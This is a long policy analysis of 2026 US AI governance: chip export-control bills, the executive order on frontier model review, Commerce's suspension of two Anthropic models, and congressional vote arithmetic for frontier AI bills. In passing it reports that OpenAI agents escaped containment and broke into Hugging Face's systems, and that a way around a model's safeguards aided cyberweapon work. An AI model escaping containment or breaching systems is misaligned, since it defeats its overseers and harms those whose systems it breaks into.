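Negotiators shortened the Blackwell ban from two years. If Trump signed the bill in mid-December 2026, the ban could expire in June 2028, about seven months before he leaves office. The April text would also have cancelled existing licences for chips like the H200 and frozen new ones until the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. Banks's July summary, in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), mentions the strategy but not the cancellation or the freeze, so negotiators may have dropped both.

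**The Chip Security Act** would require companies to track advanced chips after export. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed several ways to do this, including inspections, inventories and location checks over the internet. In a location check, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in Beijing.

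This would not reveal who is using the chip, because a Chinese company can rent computing power in a foreign data centre without moving any hardware. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the version of OVERWATCH headed for the defence bill includes language on remote access, backed by the Republican senator Dave McCormick.

**The MATCH Act** would restrict exports to China of the machines that make chips, which China could otherwise use to replace the chips that America withholds. The most important foreign suppliers are ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Allied governments would have 150 days to match American controls. If they did not, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies, claiming authority over foreign machines that rely on American technology (ChinaTalk, *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*).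 The bill names five Chinese chip companies, including Huawei and SMIC, whose factories would lose access to new equipment and technical support (Senate Democrats).

The Senate bill originally called for a policy of denying licences to service machines at those factories (U.S. Congress). Negotiators softened this so that ASML could apply for American permission to service restricted machines in China. The effect of the change will depend on how often the Commerce Department grants permission.

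### What changed between the two defence bills

The hawks were better prepared in the House this time. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 to approve OVERWATCH, which the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, had introduced. Sacks had publicly agreed with a post calling the bill an attack on presidential authority. Shortly before the vote, about a dozen conservative influencers posted similar criticisms, two of them with the same typo. Mast accused Nvidia of paying for the posts, but Khawam notes that Nvidia had not confirmed any connection.

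The committee approved the Chip Security Act in March, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. The vote was 42–0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the case had given the bill new urgency.

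The six original Senate sponsors of OVERWATCH, including Banks, Warren and Tom Cotton, were three Republicans and three Democrats (FDD Action (2026)). Chuck Schumer and another Democrat introduced MATCH with two Republicans. In July Senate leaders put all three measures into the manager's amendment, a package of changes that a bill's leaders agree on. *Tech* (2026), a news item reposted by Banks's office, described this as a sign of broad support among senior senators, although the technology industry strongly opposed all three.

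The defence bill was less certain to pass than usual. Senate Democrats voted that week against starting debate on it because of its cost and the war in Iran. The House passed its own version by only 216–212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

A scandal weakened Nvidia in November, when reports emerged that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. Some reports said she was suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence, but Jensen Huang disputes that she is a Chinese asset. He resigned, and Nvidia reinstated him within two weeks. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that during his absence Trump telephoned him twice and Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure the company's board about his return.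 The Commerce Department also issued a rule to close a loophole in its chip controls. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

On 3 December Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes hostile questions from both parties. Warren dismissed the relationship as a side issue and asked why the government had let Nvidia profit at the expense of national security (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. But he said Nvidia had complied with the law, and in his prepared statement he denied that it had knowingly sold to companies that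 diverted chips (CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026)). A Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

Shortly before the hearing began, Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, approved adding the three measures to the defence bill. His was the last approval leaders needed, and he had not signalled support before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The scandal probably made it harder for Scott to keep the measures out in December, though it can't explain why they were in the Senate package in July.

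Nvidia also had less to lose than a year earlier. By December it had stopped selling licensed H200s and told investors to expect no revenue from China. Three days before the hearing, it announced that many foreign customers would have to install software that can track its chips. Banks complained to Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill in 2025, but now seemed to support it. Huang replied that he did not recall the comment.

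### The case against the measures

Opponents argue that export limits cost American and allied companies money they could spend on better technology. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from selling less advanced chips to China in its latest quarter, and ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, according to Faisal. A ban on Blackwell sales to China costs Nvidia nothing immediately, because the government already forbids them, but it rules out a market that could be worth tens of billions of dollars.

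Sacks's argument about self-reliance is harder to judge. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers gained customers at home while American controls were in force, as he would expect. But when Trump allowed H20 sales again, China told its companies not to buy the chips, and it hesitated over the H200 as well. Some analysts think it is bargaining for better chips. Either way, China appears determined to build its own industry even if Nvidia can sell there, which weakens the case for selling. MATCH partly answers Sacks, because it would limit Chinese chipmakers' access to the foreign machines they need to replace American chips.

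In *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, Chow (2026) reported the Chinese embassy's warning that disrupting supply chains "serves no one's interest". That objection is stronger against MATCH than against the other two measures, because MATCH could force a dispute with the Dutch and Japanese governments, whose cooperation the controls need.

Others object to putting export controls in the defence bill. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) for a bill without measures that could harm the chip industry. Complicated trade rules would probably get closer scrutiny in a separate bill. But Kraus found in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026) that most successful federal AI lawmaking since ChatGPT's release has taken place in the annual defence bill rather than in separate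 bills.

### Defeating Trump or writing down his policy

As of 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had not released the final text but were expected to within days. As of July, the administration had not taken a public position on the three measures, and Faisal's account of the December agreement mentions neither an endorsement nor a veto threat from Trump. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, officials had given technical help on the Chip Security Act, which its supporters presented as carrying out Trump's action plan.

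In 2025 Trump clearly opposed the hawks, and they lost. The 2026 package is a weaker test of whether they can win against his opposition, because its best-known provision, the Blackwell ban, would not reverse a decision he has made. Banks promotes the ban as a way to "reinforce President Trump's policy". It would still take away an option, since Trump had earlier suggested that he might allow sales of a weaker Blackwell chip.

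Reviewing H200 licences goes more directly against Trump's policy, but he could usually veto a resolution blocking a sale. If the Commerce Department notified Congress of a sale of 100,000 H200s, and 60 senators and 280 representatives voted to block it, Trump could veto their resolution. If everyone voted, they would be seven votes short of an override in the Senate and ten short in the House, and the sale would go ahead. Congress has had a similar power over arms sales since the 1970s. According to Khawam, its members have introduced about 300 resolutions against such sales, and none has ultimately stopped one.

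The arms sales process still has some effect because, when a senior committee member objects, officials usually hold off and settle the matter in private. Chip sales might work the same way if the administration needed those members' help with something else. Congress has also used a defence bill to tighten export controls that a president had loosened. The bill for fiscal 1999 moved control of satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the stricter State Department. President Clinton faced a Congress run by the other party, however, and the 2026 measures come from a Republican Congress under a Republican president.

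So far Congress looks closer to writing Trump's existing limits into law than to defeating him, but it has not waited for his permission. House Republicans backed OVERWATCH while his adviser was attacking it, and Senate leaders included all three measures before the administration had taken a position on them. If officials now lobbied against the H200 review and it survived anyway, that would be good evidence that hawks can beat a president of their own party.

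### From chips to models

A senator who votes for export controls on AI chips may still oppose compulsory safety tests for American models. American AI developers gain when their Chinese rivals have fewer chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared selling advanced chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Rules on models, however, would impose costs on American developers, and some of the companies that support chip controls might oppose those rules.

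OVERWATCH combines restrictions on China with lighter rules for Americans. The April text would let approved American cloud companies place chips in most other countries without the usual licences. This fits the deregulatory stance, because the aim is to spread American AI and keep China behind. The Commerce Department has also applied export controls to AI models, but restricting which foreigners may use a model does not necessarily make it safer.

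Chip controls could reduce pressure for rules on AI models, because a senator could cite them as proof of having acted on AI and do nothing more. But if the controls kept China further behind, they would also weaken the administration's argument that such rules put the American lead at risk.

The Chip Security Act comes closest to a rule on American technology, because it would require companies to monitor their own products for security reasons. Security hawks failed to impose a comparable requirement on encryption software in the 1990s. The act would cover only exported chips, and Nvidia has already begun to adopt tracking. Requiring AI developers to guard model weights against theft would be a fairly small step from there, but requiring them to test what their models can do would need a different justification.

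## The White House turn to reviewing frontier models

Export controls also gave the administration a way to take an American AI model off the market. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, and for 18 days the company could not offer them to the general public anywhere. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing requirement for AI. The administration made this shift through executive action, without a new law from Congress on frontier models.

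### The order that Trump postponed

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find security flaws in software. Banks and hospitals could use such a model to repair their systems, but criminals could also use it to break in, as the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) explains. After weeks of internal discussion, White House officials drafted an order asking developers to submit certain frontier models for review at least 90 days before release. They showed the draft to companies in mid-May, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

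Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the signing that day, while executives were travelling to the ceremony (Fortune, 2026). He told reporters that the order "could have been a blocker" (Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked*, 2026). He also worried that it would shrink the American lead over China, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026). David Sacks, who had left his White House job in March, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had lobbied against the draft, as, reportedly, had Elon Musk. OpenAI reportedly supported it.

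On 2 June Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409. It cut the government's review from 90 days to 30, after which Sacks dropped his opposition. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the following process:

1. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their ability to carry out cyber operations.
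2. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The public could wait much longer than 30 days for a model. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long a model can stay with one. If the government took 30 days and the partners took another 60, the public would wait 90 days, as long as the review in the draft.

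Section 3 of the order states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models. But section 5 leaves agencies the powers they already have by law, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June together with Fable 5, a version for the general public. On 12 June it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

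The two sides disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises Sacks's account, in which a company that both sides trusted, reportedly Amazon, found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help make a cyberweapon work, and Anthropic then refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The letter gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders had little evidence to judge who was right.

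On 26 June Commerce let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch but changed its plans at the government's request. Lutnick withdrew the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and the public could use Fable again by 1 July. About a week later, the administration told OpenAI it could release GPT-5.6 widely.

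### What export control law can reach

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in 2018 as part of the defence bill that dropped the ban on ZTE. Under the act, Commerce can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter takes effect at once, without public comment. Officials had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chip technology to China, but never this broadly, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*.

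The rules also cover some transfers inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in California, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. It is less clear whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. The legal case depends on what officials treat as the export.

| What counts as the export | Legal basis | Whom a control would affect |
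|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Clearest | Mainly foreign employees, because users never receive the weights |
| Particular dangerous answers | Arguable | Foreigners seeking, for example, help with a cyberattack |
| Any use of the model | Doubtful | Every foreign user |

The June letter took the broadest approach. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds little support for it in Commerce's own rules, which have treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls. Commerce could reply that a foreign company can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on the first model's answers. But engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the rules still don't treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

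The letter also cited a rule on military intelligence users from a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but the letter's controls applied to foreigners from every country. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of American technology, so many members apparently thought existing law did not cover such use. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the letter, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide.

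Even on the broadest reading, export controls apply only to foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, it could have kept serving every American. Commerce can't use these controls to make a developer test a model offered only to Americans, and they are a poor basis for requiring companies to publish safety plans or report accidents.

A general licence to release AI models, like the approval drug companies need for a new medicine, would require an act of Congress, because federal agencies have only the powers the law gives them. Just Security expects courts to block any permit system that lacks a plausible basis in statute, and notes that Trump's order cites no specific statute.

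### A framework that few people have read

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary review. On 3 August the White House said they had met the deadline, but it would not disclose the framework's contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House briefed a group of companies the next day. The framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A covered model must also have "state-of-the-art" abilities, a term the framework does not clearly define.

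Axios reported in September that companies at the briefing could not scan or photograph the document, so they had to rely on memory. The final version had no process for companies to report accidents to the public. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

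There is a good reason to keep some of this secret. If the exact test were known, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. These risks are a reason to classify the test, which the government has done, but a much weaker reason to hide the definitions and procedures. The framework itself is not classified, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

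Secrecy hurts smaller companies most. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that the largest developers knew the rules while everyone else had to guess. Vance had warned in Paris that regulation would favour incumbents, and a secret voluntary scheme may do so even more than a published law. According to Semafor, secrecy could also weaken the review, because companies that missed the briefing may avoid a process they know little about.

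Excluding open models spares their developers, many of them small, from review. But it also leaves out the models hardest to withdraw, since a developer can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

Discretion lets officials act quickly. Lutnick's letter took effect within hours, whereas Congress had failed for years to pass a children's safety bill that nearly every senator supported. But officials can also use discretion to reward friends and punish enemies. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuses the Democrats. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but it would be difficult to detect without public criteria.

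The sudden shutdown also hurt people who were using the models for defence and angered Europeans, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. A published process could have included smaller steps, such as limiting a model's cyber abilities while its developer fixed a flaw. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) mainly criticises the government for having no such proportionate remedies.

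### Voluntary review or licensing

The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that the administration has created a licensing system in practice. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, uses the same description. Adam Conner, the center's vice president for technology policy, wrote both pieces, so they represent one analyst's view.

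But critics with different politics agree with him. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the White House was building a "de facto licensing regime". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes the same argument, as its writer had already done when Trump signed the order, before the Anthropic letter. A prediction is more persuasive than an interpretation made afterwards, although this writer opposed the order and had a reason to see the prediction confirmed.

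The administration says that review remains voluntary and that the Anthropic case was about a specific danger. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, defended the letter before a House committee in July. Asked whether Amazon's chief executive had prompted it, he replied that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. But he also told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's process, according to S&P Global (2026). That statement makes it hard to call the process fully voluntary.

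Still, a licensing law would forbid companies to release a covered model without permission, and would normally set out how to get it. Trump's order does neither, so developers can legally skip the review, though doing so risks a letter like the one Anthropic received.

How much they fear that letter depends on how long a shutdown might last. If a new model would earn its developer $10 million a day, waiting 30 days for a review would cost $300 million, while an 18-day shutdown would cost $180 million. On these figures alone, the developer would lose less by skipping the review, even if it were certain to be punished. But the next shutdown could last for months, and customers might leave for a competitor. Because officials have set no limits on the penalty, even a cautious company that doubts their legal authority has a reason to cooperate.

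The licensing interpretation is therefore right about the pressure on the leading developers, but it overstates how settled the system is. If a developer released a model as capable as Fable without a review and the government did nothing, that would clearly show that the voluntary label is accurate.

### Why the White House changed course

The timing suggests that concern about cyber capabilities and pressure from security officials led the White House to review frontier models. The discussions followed the announcement of Mythos in April. The order provides for testing models only for cyber abilities, and the NSA decides which models it covers. In June an official told Axios that Anthropic's model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Security agencies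 also wanted to use these models. On 5 June Trump issued a memorandum directing them to make the most advanced ones broadly available to national security staff, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Public opinion explains much less. Voters worried about jobs, children and electricity bills, none of which the order addresses. Pew had also found no rise in general concern about AI between 2023 and mid-2025. A White House trying to reassure voters would have had good reason to publish the framework. But officials told companies in August that they planned a public event to promote the framework, so they may have hoped for some political credit. Public worry probably made the order safer to sign without determining what was in it.

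The administration's quarrel with Anthropic is a more serious alternative explanation for the June letter. In February the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop limits on the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated when Commerce acted in June. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other companies' models with comparable abilities.

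But a grudge against Anthropic can't explain why the White House drafted a review for all leading developers, or why it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Anthropic received an order and OpenAI only a request, but this isn't necessarily favouritism, because officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to pause its release, without success. The quarrel may have made officials quicker to issue an order, but it probably did not cause the wider change in policy.

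Industry also influenced the result, though companies wanted different things. OpenAI reportedly backed the 90-day draft, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for government power to block dangerous models days before he received the letter. Both companies disliked how the government then used its power. OpenAI accepted the limited release of GPT-5.6 but did not want this kind of government vetting to become routine, according to Stratfor. Sacks and his allies got the review shortened but could not stop it. Companies seem to have affected the terms of the review more than the decision to have one.

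The White House most likely turned to reviewing frontier models because a new capability gave security officials an argument that Trump accepted, even though his friends in industry disliked it. This fits the account by Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, in which a security threat lets the executive act outside ordinary procedure. Administration officials restricted an American company in an afternoon, after hawks in Congress had spent years trying to restrict foreign ones.

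### What Trump has said since

Trump's statements on AI risk in the autumn were mixed. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). Three weeks later he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*).

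On 19 November, Trump told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). His party had lost both chambers of Congress sixteen days earlier, but he still opposed binding rules, at least in public.

These statements are less contradictory if Trump distinguishes controls he can adjust himself from rules that would bind both him and the companies. The review and the task force both leave decisions with officials who answer to him. He may also have been speaking to different audiences. Either way, his willingness to manage AI risks is weak evidence that he would sign a law.

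### How long the shift could last

A president can cancel Executive Order 14409 as easily as Trump cancelled Biden's order. Trump could also leave it in place but stop asking companies for models. Sacks held no White House job when he helped delay the order and shorten the review, so companies have reason to think private lobbying could weaken the order further.

The government's capacity to test models may decline even if the order survives. The order provides no new money, and the cybersecurity agency that helps run the process has lost a third of its staff under Trump, according to the Brennan Center. But once the NSA has a working test for dangerous cyber abilities, a later Congress could build a compulsory system around it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes this test as the order's most useful contribution.

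The power Lutnick used could outlast the review. It comes from a law that remains in force, and no court had ruled against his interpretation before he withdrew the letter. A future president could use the same power for a better or worse reason. A statute could limit that power and give developers a way to appeal. A president could not revoke the statute alone, though it might not be enforced, as Trump's treatment of the TikTok law showed.

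## Federal bills on frontier models and the votes they need

Unlike Trump's executive order, a federal statute could make testing of frontier models compulsory and keep it compulsory under the next president. By September 2026 members of both parties had introduced bills on frontier models. None reached the floor of either chamber before the election, although a series of accidents and warnings had alarmed many members of Congress.

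### The September alarm

In July some of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI (2026), a research institute on AI law, says that by late August OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had announced serious failures to contain agents.

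In September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the warnings revived stalled bills. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, who had introduced a Senate bill on AI testing a year earlier, asked congressional leaders for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote. Legislators responded to the alarm by returning to proposals they had already drafted, as Kingdon would have expected.

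But Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing about AI before it left for a six-week recess that ran past Election Day. He told reporters that the companies could regulate themselves, and that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its edge over China. The argument about a moratorium hardly applies to Hawley and Blumenthal's proposal, which was to test AI.

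Senate Republican whip John Barrasso pointed to the short time left and other priorities. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that neither party had united behind a plan and that no bill seemed to have enough support. Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that only a weak measure on AI's electricity costs had a plausible chance of passing before the election.

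Trump gave Republicans another reason to wait. Besides calling the danger a hoax, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that we already "have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" These comments support the idea that he objects less to power over AI companies than to rules he can't adjust.

Solender argues that the two parties still cooperate in crises, citing 2021 and 2022, when Congress passed large bills on infrastructure and semiconductors and the first major gun safety law in decades. But President Biden wanted all three laws, so they show that a crisis can produce votes from both parties, but not that it can overcome a president's opposition.

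### What the bills would require

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main requirement | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | One Republican, one Democrat | Energy Department tests of advanced AI | No floor vote |
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Published safety frameworks; three years of preemption | No floor vote |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | A "kill switch"; government power to order shutdowns | No floor vote |
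| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban on superintelligence; pause in advanced development | No floor vote |
| Trahan's November plan | Trahan | Federal minimum that states can exceed | Proposal for the next Congress |
| Casar's November plan | Casar | Ban on AI that builds better AI | Priority for the next Congress |

All the bills introduced in the current Congress expire when it ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to start again.

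The Hawley–Blumenthal bill comes closest to a licence. The Energy Department, which runs the national nuclear weapons laboratories, would test advanced models for dangers that include escaping human control. Developers would have to take part before deploying a model or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Hawley presents the bill as a modest step, telling Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". A Republican who accepts Trump's review could therefore support the bill as a way to make that review permanent, though making it compulsory rather than voluntary would be a large change.

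The FRONTIER Act would make large developers publish safety frameworks, much as California's law does. Trahan wants the Commerce Department to be responsible for AI safety so that the work is visible to the public "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus". Security hawks may prefer to leave the work with the NSA, as Trump's order does, so the choice of agency could divide people who agree that somebody should examine the models.

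Lieu and Moran's bill would require a switch that lets a human turn off a powerful model. This may add little for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, since Anthropic shut off two models within hours in June. A switch on those servers also wouldn't stop a copy that had escaped or been stolen. The more important part of the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. This would give the government a clear legal basis for acting against a model offered only to Americans, which export control law does not provide.

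The proposal from Sanders and Casar goes much further. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) describes a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. As the title suggests, the magazine thinks the list would cover systems that people already use. In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders again urged a ban and called AI a "national emergency", according to Newsweek.

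In November, Casar made a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, his priority. The ban would not affect most existing products, but Congress would have to distinguish an engineer who uses AI to fix code from a company whose AI designs its next model. Trahan's move to floor preemption that month removes the feature of her earlier bill that many Democrats disliked most and that gave Republicans the best reason to vote for it.

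### Divisions inside each party

Not every Republican leader agrees with Johnson that companies can police themselves. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, has been writing a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not released it by mid-September, but aides told Roll Call that it builds on an AI innovation and accountability bill that the two senators got through committee in the previous Congress. Ted Cruz, who championed the moratorium on state laws, has also worked on the new bill. Their involvement suggests the bill would set a light federal standard that industry could accept.

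Other Republicans want more. Thom Tillis, the only senator to vote for keeping the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, rejected Trump's claim that AI risk is a hoax. He wanted companies to write the rules first and Congress to make some of them law, with consequences for companies that broke them, but he is retiring. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, appeared at the same Washington event on AI as Sanders in September, so some of the demand for limits comes from Trump's movement. But Bannon has no vote in Congress, and only a few Republican members have sponsored or cosponsored a frontier AI bill.

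Democrats disagree about how far to go. Sanders and Casar want prohibitions. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants strong federal standards and independent testing, and opposes preemption if the standards are weak. She would normally become the committee's chair in January. In 2022 she held out for stronger enforcement in data privacy legislation, and none passed, so her support may be harder to win than the number of Democratic senators suggests.

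Some other Democrats have looked for Republican partners. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, founded a House caucus for small AI businesses that wants to help write a federal framework. Hakeem Jeffries, whom Democrats have chosen as the next Speaker, has cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party is doing on AI, but that is not a promise to give her bill a vote.

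Democrats also disagree about which committee should handle AI. Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee on AI while challenging Chuck Schumer for the Senate leadership. Schumer won on 1 December, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026), but leadership races depend on so many other things that the result is weak evidence of what senators think of the idea. In the House, Lieu has privately proposed a bipartisan select committee.

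A single committee on AI could develop expertise and stop several chairs from fighting over the same bill. But select committees often can't send legislation to the floor. A specialised committee can also end up protecting the industry it oversees, as the joint committee on nuclear power did in Baumgartner and Jones's account. If jurisdiction over AI stays divided among the committees on commerce, banking, defence and the courts, critics who fail in one can try another.

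### The votes in the new Congress

Democrats had won 260 House seats by 4 December, with two races still uncalled, giving them their largest majority since the 1990 elections (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). They will have 56 Senate seats, including two independents who caucus with them (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*; Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*).

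If every member votes and every Democrat supports a bill, the number of Republicans it needs is the threshold minus the number of Democrats:

60 − 56 = 4 to end debate in the Senate

67 − 56 = 11 to override a veto in the Senate

290 − 260 = 30 to override a veto in the House

| Vote | Republicans needed in early 2025 | Republicans needed in January 2027 | Share of the new Republican members |
|---|---|---|---|
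| End debate in the Senate | 13 | 4 | 9% |
| Override in the Senate | 20 | 11 | 25% |
| Override in the House | 75 | 30 | About 17% |

The House figure falls to 28 if Democrats win both remaining races. A bill should pass the House fairly easily, because Democrats can lose 42 of their own members and still have the 218 votes they need if everyone votes. Democratic leaders will also decide what reaches the floor, which removes the obstacle that stopped net neutrality. But they might block a bill themselves, as a Democratic Speaker did with the data privacy bill to protect California's law.

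Ending debate in the Senate also looks achievable. Hawley already supports compulsory testing, so a bill like his would need three more Republicans. Overriding a veto is much harder. Trump can block an override by keeping either 34 of the 44 Republican senators or 146 of the 173 to 175 House Republicans.

An override requires two-thirds of those voting, so absences can lower the number of votes needed. If three Republican senators stayed away, 65 votes would be enough, and only nine would have to come from Republicans. A senator reluctant to defy Trump openly could therefore help a little by missing the vote.

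These figures assume that Democrats stay united. If five Democratic senators opposed a bill, it would need nine Republican votes to end debate and 16 to override a veto. Five could easily oppose a strict bill, because the party won Senate seats in conservative states such as Kansas and Alaska, and those senators may not want to run for reelection as supporters of a ban.

The election probably also made the remaining Republicans harder to persuade. Many of those who lost had held competitive seats, where an AI safety bill might have helped them. Those who remain tend to hold safer seats and may worry more about a Trump-backed primary challenger. This only partly offsets the election's other effect in the pivot model, where replacing Republicans with Democrats moved the deciding vote towards regulation.

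### Trump's veto record

Trump has vetoed two bills since January 2025, one about a water pipeline in Colorado and the other about land used by the Miccosukee tribe in Florida. Both had passed Congress without recorded opposition. In January 2026 the House voted 248–177 to override the pipeline veto, 36 votes short of the required two-thirds, and 236–188 to override the other, which also fell short.

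No House Republican had tried to stop these bills, but most withdrew their support once it meant defying Trump. The bills were minor, so members may have seen little reason to annoy him. An AI bill might matter more to their voters, but it would also matter more to Trump and to the industry. Even a wide margin for an AI bill before a veto threat would be weak evidence that the bill could survive one.

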